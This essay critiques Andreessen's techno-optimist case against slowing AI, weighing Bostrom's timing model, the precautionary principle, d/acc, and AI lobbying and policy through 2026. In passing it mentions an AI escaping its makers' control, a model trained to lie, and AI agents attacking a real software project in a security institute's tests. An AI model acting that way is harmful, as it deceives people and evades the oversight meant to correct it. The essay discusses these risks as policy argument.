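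In the manifesto, Andreessen writes far more about abundance than about medicine. On Jones's figures, making all goods "as cheap as pencils" would justify only a small risk of extinction, so the few lines about saving lives are the strongest part of Andreessen's case for speed.

Jones compares using AI with not using it, and notes that it may be better to wait while people make AI safer. Tom Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, extended Jones's model to include pauses. After correcting an error in his code in August 2025, he found that some pause was best in certain cases.

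Timing is the main subject of Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. This is the same Nick Bostrom whose 2019 paper alarmed the founders of e/acc, but here he is much closer to Andreessen. He points out that 170,000 people die every day, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Without superintelligence, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. If it goes well, people stop ageing and live about 1,400 years. For a choice between launching now and never launching, life expectancy rises if

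(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below 97%.

Few people face that choice, since waiting is usually possible. Bostrom therefore lets the risk shrink over time and finds the delay *t* that gives people now alive the longest expected lives:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*(*m₀* + *r*) / (*m₀* − *m₁*) ]

Here *p* is the risk of extinction from launching today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk, and *m₀* and *m₁* are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). Suppose safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. The best delay is then about eight months if the risk today is 20%, and just over nine years if it is 50%. In both cases, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%, which most people would find shockingly high.

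Part of the reason is that Bostrom's death rate is too high for short delays. He assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, which gives the right average of 40 remaining years of life, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.75% of the world's population a year. With that rate in the same formula, people should wait until the risk falls to about 6%. The right death rate would rise during a long delay, as those now alive grew older.

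Bostrom also considers a world in which safety research speeds up once people have the finished system to study. The best plan is then often to develop the system quickly and pause for some months or a few years before releasing it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Even on his assumptions, which favour speed, Andreessen's claim that "any deceleration" costs lives is too strong, because a short and well-timed pause saves lives on average. But Bostrom warns that a pause might come too early, push research into secret or military projects, or turn into a permanent ban. He doesn't think his models support any particular policy by themselves.

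The largest omission in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is future generations, which Bostrom deliberately leaves out by counting only people who already exist. In 2003 he had shown that very long delays could be worthwhile if future generations count too. In the online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that the narrower view "obviously shouldn't be the basis of societal decision-making". The reply was that voters and governments already give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. That is true, but it doesn't show that they are right to do so.

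### The precautionary principle

Andreessen blames the precautionary principle for much of the delay in technology. He writes that it would have prevented "virtually all progress since man first harnessed fire" and that its inventors meant it to stop civilian nuclear power.

The claim about nuclear power is historically wrong. The precautionary principle comes from the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, which West German lawmakers developed in the 1970s in response to dying forests and polluted seas. They wanted to restrict pollutants before scientists had proved which ones did the damage. The University of Copenhagen's glossary entry *Precautionary principle* also describes it as a response to human changes to the environment. The policy analyst Konrad von Moltke explained the idea to British readers under its English name in 1988. By then, American utilities had ordered no new reactors for about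 ten years. In 1992 the members of the United Nations adopted the principle in the Rio Declaration, again to protect the environment.

Opponents of nuclear power did use precautionary arguments, and Andreessen has a point about the results. Where countries burned coal instead of building reactors, the smoke killed people. But that is an objection to counting the dangers of reactors while ignoring those of coal, and a supporter of precaution could make it too.

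Whether the precautionary principle would have stopped progress depends on the version. The weak version lets governments act against a serious danger before they have proof. The Rio Declaration, for example, holds that "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Applied to early uses of fire, this rule would have led to precautions, such as keeping fires away from bedding, rather than a ban.

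The strong version of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to do something new. The United Nations' World Charter for Nature of 1982 says that activities should not go ahead when people do not fully understand their possible harms. Andreessen is right about this version, because nobody could have shown in advance that fire was safe. Max More, a transhumanist philosopher, had similarly objected years earlier in *The Proactionary Principle* that the precautionary principle biases institutions towards the status quo. A strict reading would also rule out the bans it is used to justify, because banning a vaccine, for example, may do harm and nobody can prove that the ban is safe.

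Andreessen attributes something like the strong version of the precautionary principle to safety advocates. In his June essay for a16z, he says they demand a "precautionary stance" because people like him cannot rule out a catastrophe. Some of them do argue that way. But Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban because they think building superintelligence would probably cause extinction, and that argument doesn't need the precautionary principle. Others weigh the costs and benefits and consider even a one-in-ten risk far too high. On Jones's figures, they are right if AI brings only wealth, but wrong if it also halves the death rate and people must accept it now or never.

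The weak version is enough to justify most milder proposals, such as compulsory safety tests. A rule that forbids companies to release a powerful model until they have shown it to be safe is closer to the strong version. Governments already apply such rules to new drugs and airliners. The rules have slowed both industries, sometimes too much, but companies still bring out new products in both.

### Misuse and China

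In the June essay, Andreessen does accept two dangers from AI. He agrees that it will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments do harm, and he calls Chinese dominance of AI the "single greatest risk".

Andreessen's first remedy for misuse is existing law. Hacking the Pentagon, robbing a bank and making a biological weapon are already crimes, and he knows of no proposed misuse that isn't. The law can deter people who fear prison, but it does much less to deter a terrorist who expects to die, and prosecuting someone after a pandemic doesn't bring back the victims. Andreessen recognises this and says the authorities should prevent such crimes where they can, but not by banning AI. He wants people to use AI for cyber security, biological defence and the hunt for terrorists. To counter fake videos, he proposes cryptographic signatures that let people prove a recording is genuine.

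These are good ideas. But Andreessen also reasons that the capabilities that make AI dangerous in bad hands make it equally powerful in good ones. This doesn't follow, because attack can be much easier or much harder than defence. An attacker needs to release a new virus only once, while defenders have to detect it, design a vaccine and get it to billions of people. In software, defenders may do better, because they can use AI to find and fix flaws before they release a program. Which side has the advantage depends on the field, so each field has to be examined separately.

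Andreessen writes that China's government sees AI as a means of controlling its population and intends to export that system. He wants the West to win the race by building AI and spreading it through the economy as fast as possible, which he compares to Ronald Reagan's strategy against the Soviet Union. The concern is reasonable, and Bostrom also warns that if some countries pause, development may continue in the least cooperative states. But Andreessen objects when safety advocates ask people to act against a grave possible harm before anyone can prove it will happen, and he asks his readers to do the same about China.

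Moving faster is also a poor way to address any danger except losing the race. If an AI system might escape its makers' control, it matters little which country made it. A lead over China would be useful partly because the leader could use some of it to slow down and work on safety, and Bostrom considers this one of the more attractive kinds of pause. Andreessen never suggests doing this. His Reagan comparison also leaves out the 1987 treaty in which Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles and allow inspections. Bostrom mentions a similar deal for AI, in which the United States and China would both suspend large training runs for a limited time and allow inspections. Such a deal might fail, since AI is harder to count than missiles, but it is an alternative to racing or surrendering.

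### Buterin's d/acc and Silver's tally

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied to the manifesto six weeks later in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He agrees with Andreessen that delay is harmful, and calls the cost of even a decade's delay "incredibly high". He points to a chart of life expectancy over the past century, on which even the effect of the world wars is small beside the gains from better food, sanitation and medicine. When he polled people about a technology too dangerous for everyone to have, they overwhelmingly preferred a ten-year delay to letting anyone monopolise it, which worried him.

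Buterin says accelerationists see danger behind us and utopia ahead, whereas he sees danger behind us and several paths ahead, some good and some bad. He therefore thinks direction matters as well as speed, and that people have to choose the direction because the pursuit of profit will not automatically lead to a good one. He considers AI different from other technologies and worth unusual care. His programme, d/acc, in which the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential, calls for speeding up technologies that protect people, including defences against disease, cyber attacks and false information, more than those that help attackers.

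Andreessen and Buterin both want defensive AI, and they would fund many of the same projects on cyber security and disease. But Buterin wants defence to improve faster than attack, while Andreessen wants to speed up everything. If attack and defence both improve twice as fast, people may be no safer than before, and they have less time to notice what is going wrong.

Andreessen's own evidence supports Buterin's argument about profit. If innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create, as Nordhaus estimated, investors have little reason to fund the technologies that would benefit people most. A system that detects new viruses early protects people who never paid for it, so a venture capitalist may well prefer to fund a photo app.

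Many technologies help both attackers and defenders, which is a problem for d/acc. A program that finds flaws in software helps the company that wants to fix them and the thief who wants to exploit them. It is also unclear whether better vaccines and encryption would help much against a superintelligent AI with harmful goals, and Buterin discusses superintelligence as a separate problem.

The statistician Nate Silver also likes most of the manifesto, and agreed with 84% of the about 108 statements he counted in it. He thought the others exaggerated, and he objected to accelerationism where AI might threaten humanity's existence. Andreessen could fairly cite the 84% against anyone who calls his critics enemies of technology. But the statements are not equally important. Someone can agree with him about electric light, vaccines and falling prices and still want AI companies to slow down, because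 none of those ever had a realistic chance of killing everyone.

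## Grouping the critics together and questioning their motives

Andreessen treats the twelve names on his first list as one campaign. He says it has run for sixty years, largely on ideas taken from Communism. In the June essay he also explains why he thinks people join the part that concerns AI. He says that some are naive, many are paid, and the movement has turned into a cult. If he were right, readers could dismiss many objections without examining them.

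### Do the twelve names belong together?

Mike Masnick, who agrees with "60 to 70%" of what Andreessen says, replied in Techdirt's *New Year's Message* (2023) that "basically none" of the twelve ideas come from communism. He is nearly right. Banks and insurers developed much of modern risk management, and a group of large financial institutions popularised the term ESG in 2004. The Club of Rome, which commissioned *The Limits to Growth*, had an Italian industrialist among its founders. De-growth has the strongest link to Marxism, through the French socialist André Gorz, but Communist governments wanted steel, dams and growth. Andreessen tells readers to "Google the Aral Sea", which Soviet irrigation schemes drained, so he blames Communism for environmental damage as well as for the idea of protecting the environment.

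Andreessen may be using "Communism" to mean experts planning other people's lives, which he had complained about to the founders of e/acc on Twitter seven months before the manifesto. That is a fair complaint about some proposals for controlling AI, but a poor description of a bank's risk department. Axios suggested, also charitably, that he put the names in quotation marks because he thinks they are good ideas taken too far. His own firm has a written code of ethics. But he gives readers no way to tell a reasonable precaution from an obstructive one.

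People who work on existential risk and people who work on AI ethics often strongly dislike each other's ideas. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of language models, runs the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). She and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Their 2024 paper, which DAIR introduces in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, traces the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) to these movements and, through them, to twentieth-century eugenics. Gebru and Torres think both accelerationists and "doomers" use imagined utopias and apocalypses to distract people from harm that AI is already doing. On their account, Andreessen belongs with the people who warn of existential risk, the first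 enemy on his list.

The critics also group different people together. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative and objects that Gebru and Torres treat very different philosophies as a single movement. Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist website LessWrong, said he was apparently great friends with cosmists but had never met one. Some of these movements share members and history, but that doesn't make someone who buys malaria nets responsible for someone else's plan to replace humanity with machines.

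Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared three of the camps using one text for each: *The Problem*, by Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Andreessen's manifesto, and DAIR's research philosophy. They read each for its picture of the future, its social values, its view of science, and how much power it leaves people to change course.

MIRI wants an international "off switch" because it expects a misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity. DAIR wants the communities that AI affects to help design it, to be paid for their part in research, and to be free to refuse it. Oldenburg and Papyshev say that DAIR regards both MIRI's panic and Andreessen's triumphalism as distractions from real risks. They also conclude that all three camps are determinists, because each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its own remedy. That seems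 too strong, since someone who warns that a bridge will collapse unless engineers repair it thinks people have a choice.

Three texts are a small sample, and the researchers picked them as typical. Still, MIRI and DAIR disagree about what the danger is and who should deal with it, which is hard to reconcile with a single campaign. A defender of Andreessen might answer that a start-up has to obey both sets of rules even if their supporters disagree. That is a reasonable complaint about the total burden of regulation, but it gives no reason to think any particular rule is bad. AI executives aren't a bloc either. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) coded 14 of their texts from 2017 to 2025 sentence by sentence and found a wide range of views, which moved further apart after ChatGPT appeared.

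The environmental names are just as mixed. The eighth Sustainable Development Goal calls for economic growth, which supporters of de-growth want rich countries to stop pursuing. Andreessen thinks growth and nature are compatible, and notes that Americans emit less carbon per head than they did a century ago. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues reply in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) that people usually respond to more efficient production by producing and consuming more. They also argue that AI will be more dangerous if companies build it in an economy devoted to growth, because competition rewards speed over safety. That is plausible, but their further claim that such an economy would train AI to pursue exponential growth as its goal is weaker, since a company's aims don't automatically pass to its software. O'Neill and colleagues do combine de-growth with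 existential risk, as Andreessen says his enemies do. But they cite only two earlier studies connecting post-growth economics with AI, which is little evidence of the sixty-year campaign he describes.

### Trust and safety

Andreessen gives a more specific reason for grouping AI alignment with trust and safety. In the June essay for a16z, he says he had "a front row seat" at the fights over social media, and he had been on Facebook's board since 2008. He accepts that every platform must restrict something, such as child pornography or incitement to violence, but he thinks that once a framework for restrictions exists, officials and activists will always demand that it cover more speech. The slippery slope, he writes, "is not a fallacy, it's an inevitability", and he expects the same to happen to AI in the name of alignment.

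Andreessen gets the history of the word "alignment" wrong. He says people worried about hate speech and misinformation brought it in recently, but MIRI was already using it for the problem of superintelligence in 2014. The writer Alan Jacobs, in margin notes on a copy of Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), also doubted that the people worried about AI are the same ones who want speech codes, since Yudkowsky "ain't exactly woke". The two concerns are connected, though, because companies use much the same training methods to make a chatbot follow instructions and to make it refuse to write certain things. Andreessen asks whose values companies will put into it, and there is no generally accepted answer.

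If rules always grew without limit, as the slippery slope argument holds, opposing censorship would be pointless, because every platform needs some rules and so would end up with censorship. Many of the rules have also shrunk since Andreessen wrote. Meta ended its American fact-checking programme in January 2025 and loosened its rules on hateful speech. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* found the profession's leaders "very, very quiet" about the retreat. In Platformer's *Trust and safety workers on why they're not speaking out*, some practitioners said they kept quiet because they didn't think they had the leverage to change their companies' positions. Neither they nor Chris Roberts, another practitioner, who regretted the "gutting of safety teams across the industry", sound like the "authoritarian hall monitors" of the June essay.

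Britain provides better evidence for Andreessen. Its Online Safety Act led many websites to check their users' ages, and privacy campaigners warn that hackers will want the resulting databases. Andreessen complained to the prime minister's office about the law, according to Muffett's *Marc Andreessen complains to Downing Street about Online Safety Act*. So rules sometimes spread, though companies and voters have also cut some back.

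Companies also have their own reasons for doing trust and safety work. Tech Policy Press traces it to 1990s web hosts such as Tripod, whose staff had to decide what customers could put on their pages. Citron and Waldman, in *The Evolution of Trust and Safety*, write that American technology companies spent decades pointing to their moderation when critics wanted to hold them accountable for abuse. Meta told the US Senate in January 2024 that about 40,000 people worked on safety and security there. Axios noted that Andreessen was denouncing work that Meta did on a large scale while he sat on its board.

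Masnick thinks good moderation protects technology, because platforms that keep their users safe give governments less reason to take control. He draws a parallel with nuclear power, saying that careless early deployment and then accidents held it back. The example is questionable, since American utilities had stopped ordering reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, in large part because of rising costs. His general point doesn't depend on this example, and it applies to AI companies whose products alarm the public.

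Andreessen has since made the argument about speech more forcefully. In *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, he told The Free Press that AI censorship is "a million times more dangerous" than social media censorship. UnHerd (2024) reported him saying that if AI comes to run schools, hospitals and government, the ultimate dystopia would be an AI "that's been programmed to lie". This is a sensible fear about alignment. To find out whether somebody has trained a model to lie, people need ways to examine what it is pursuing, and many of the researchers he attacks are trying to develop them.

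### Baptists, bootleggers and a cult

The economist Bruce Yandle noticed in the 1980s that two groups had supported bans on selling alcohol: Baptists, who thought drink was wicked, and bootleggers, who made money selling it illegally. Andreessen applies this to AI. His Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"). His bootleggers are chief executives who want regulation that keeps out start-ups and open-source rivals. He says the bootleggers win because the Baptists give them cover.

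Regulatory capture is real, and Andreessen had good reason to suspect it in 2023. Three weeks before the June essay, Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Senate that the government should license the most powerful AI models. A large company can more easily afford the lawyers needed to get a licence than a start-up can. Andreessen's main example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which was supposed to rein in banks that were "too big to fail" but left them bigger. But their growth doesn't show that they wanted the act, and they lobbied hard against much of it.

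He extends the charge to researchers. He writes that anyone who receives a salary or grant "to foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger, and that professional AI safety experts "are paid to be doomers". Jacobs followed one of the links Andreessen gave as evidence and found a Stanford project that had identified many benefits in AI and some causes for concern. Jacobs said that describing this as paid attacks was "a plain old lie". Money also doesn't explain Geoffrey Hinton's warnings very well. Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Andreessen's explanation for people who build AI and also warn about it is that confessing to a terrible invention is a way of boasting. Some of them may be boasting, but Hinton already had a secure reputation.

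The last charge is that "AI risk" has become a cult. Andreessen quotes a definition of millenarianism, the belief that a great upheaval will transform the world, and inserts AI into it in square brackets. He has some basis for the charge. He links to a former MIRI researcher's unhappy account of life around the institute, and some people in these circles do talk about the end of the world a great deal. But the definition would also fit his own writing, which promises an "intelligence takeoff" and "a material utopia". The worry also extends well beyond these Bay Area circles. In a survey that O'Neill and colleagues cite, 38% of computer scientists put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more. People who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer, but a view shared by so many respondents is hard to describe as a cult belief.

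Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he complained that Andreessen had called people names instead of answering the question. That is slightly unfair, since Andreessen also argued that the fear is a category error. Still, Andreessen spends more words on the critics' motives than on their arguments, even though he writes that it isn't enough to "impugn their motives" and promises to consider the arguments on their merits.

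### The same charge against a16z

Andreessen ends the June essay by saying that he and his firm, a16z, are "thrilled to back" as many AI engineers as they can. A few months earlier, a16z had led a $150 million investment in the chatbot company Character.AI. Strict rules might cost the firm a lot of money, so by the standard he applies to safety researchers, readers should discount what he says too.

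Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, calls techno-optimism a political project for "shielding the investor- and entrepreneur-class from democratic accountability". His example is Cruise, a driverless car company that California ordered off the roads in October 2023 after one of its cars hit a pedestrian and drove on for another 20 feet, and the company misled regulators about it. Karpf points out that if delaying AI is murder, the regulators were the killers. He thinks optimism matters much less than whether someone will support sensible rules, and says he would happily buy a beer for an optimist who does.

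The manifesto's supporters included Tobias Lütke, who runs the online shopping company Shopify, and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, in which a16z was an early investor. James Pethokoukis, of the American Enterprise Institute, interviewed Andreessen sympathetically in Faster, Please!'s *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*. Andreessen told him that people show what they really think of technology by using it, and that its critics are "all tapping away on their iPhones". Using iPhones shows that people like them, but people can like a technology and still want safeguards, as most drivers want brakes. The AI entrepreneur Gary Marcus said in a reply quoted by Fortune (2023) that an optimist can work on the risks without "casting those who recognize those risks as the enemy".

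Motives matter when we have to take somebody's word for something. If a tobacco company's scientist said smoking was safe and wouldn't show us the data, we would be right to ignore him. Motives matter much less when we can check the argument ourselves. The UK AI Security Institute's agents attacked a real software project regardless of who pays the institute's staff, and people die when a good medicine is delayed, even if a venture capitalist hopes to profit from selling it. We can't work out how likely AI is to escape human control from Andreessen's investments or the researchers' salaries.

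### From the manifesto to Washington

In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) turned the argument about capture into a political programme. They called bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups and accused big companies of using regulation to "pull the rope ladder up behind them". They promised to support politicians who helped start-ups and oppose those who didn't, regardless of party. Later that month they both endorsed Donald Trump. AI was not the only reason. The *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* page on Kris Yotam's wiki cites a New York Times report that Joe Biden's proposed minimum tax on billionaires moved Andreessen towards Trump.

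That summer a16z also fought SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which few start-ups could afford, but a16z argued that start-ups would suffer if companies stopped releasing open models for them to build on. Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed the bill, although the bootlegger theory implies that big companies would support it. The governor vetoed it in September.

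Trump took office in January 2025 and within days signed an order on "removing barriers" to American leadership in AI. The main dispute then became whether the federal government should stop states from passing their own AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ban on such laws from a budget bill. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

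In August 2025 a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped start Leading the Future, a political action committee backed by more than $100 million. It wants a single, light set of national AI rules, and its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026. These alliances don't fit a description of the dispute as Little Tech against Big Tech, since a16z was spending alongside the president of one of the largest AI companies.

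Washington has restricted AI in 2026, but the clearest new rule targets China. Data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies have needed licences for advanced chips since 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. A rule like that is easier to reconcile with Andreessen's argument about beating China than limits on American laboratories.

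Anthropic's own proposals give the bootlegger theory some support. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) described a draft law that the company had been circulating in Congress. The government could have blocked a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the law would have overridden some state laws. So a leading company was trying to write its own rules, much as Andreessen would expect. But safety advocates, whom he casts as Baptists too naive to notice this, attacked the draft as too weak, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the part about state laws.

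OpenAI's latest proposal is harder to explain as an attempt to keep out rivals. On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that the two would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. A licence fee hurts small companies most, but a cap on ability would bind the leaders first and give everyone else time to catch up. A cynic could reply that a leader who fears being overtaken might like a cap, or that making a proposal requires no sacrifice. The second reply is stronger, because no company has yet given up anything under the proposal.

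*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, September 2026) reports that a group of chatbot subscribers has taken the cynical view to court, claiming that the companies' leaders broke competition law by publicly supporting a slowdown. To win, the subscribers will have to prove that the companies made an agreement, since rivals are free to reach the same opinion separately. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had openly asked the government for a narrow exemption so that companies could discuss safety. An open request would be odd for a member of a secret cartel, but someone who wanted the "government-blessed" cartel that Andreessen warned about would also make one. Even if the subscribers prove collusion, the companies could still be right that a slowdown is needed.
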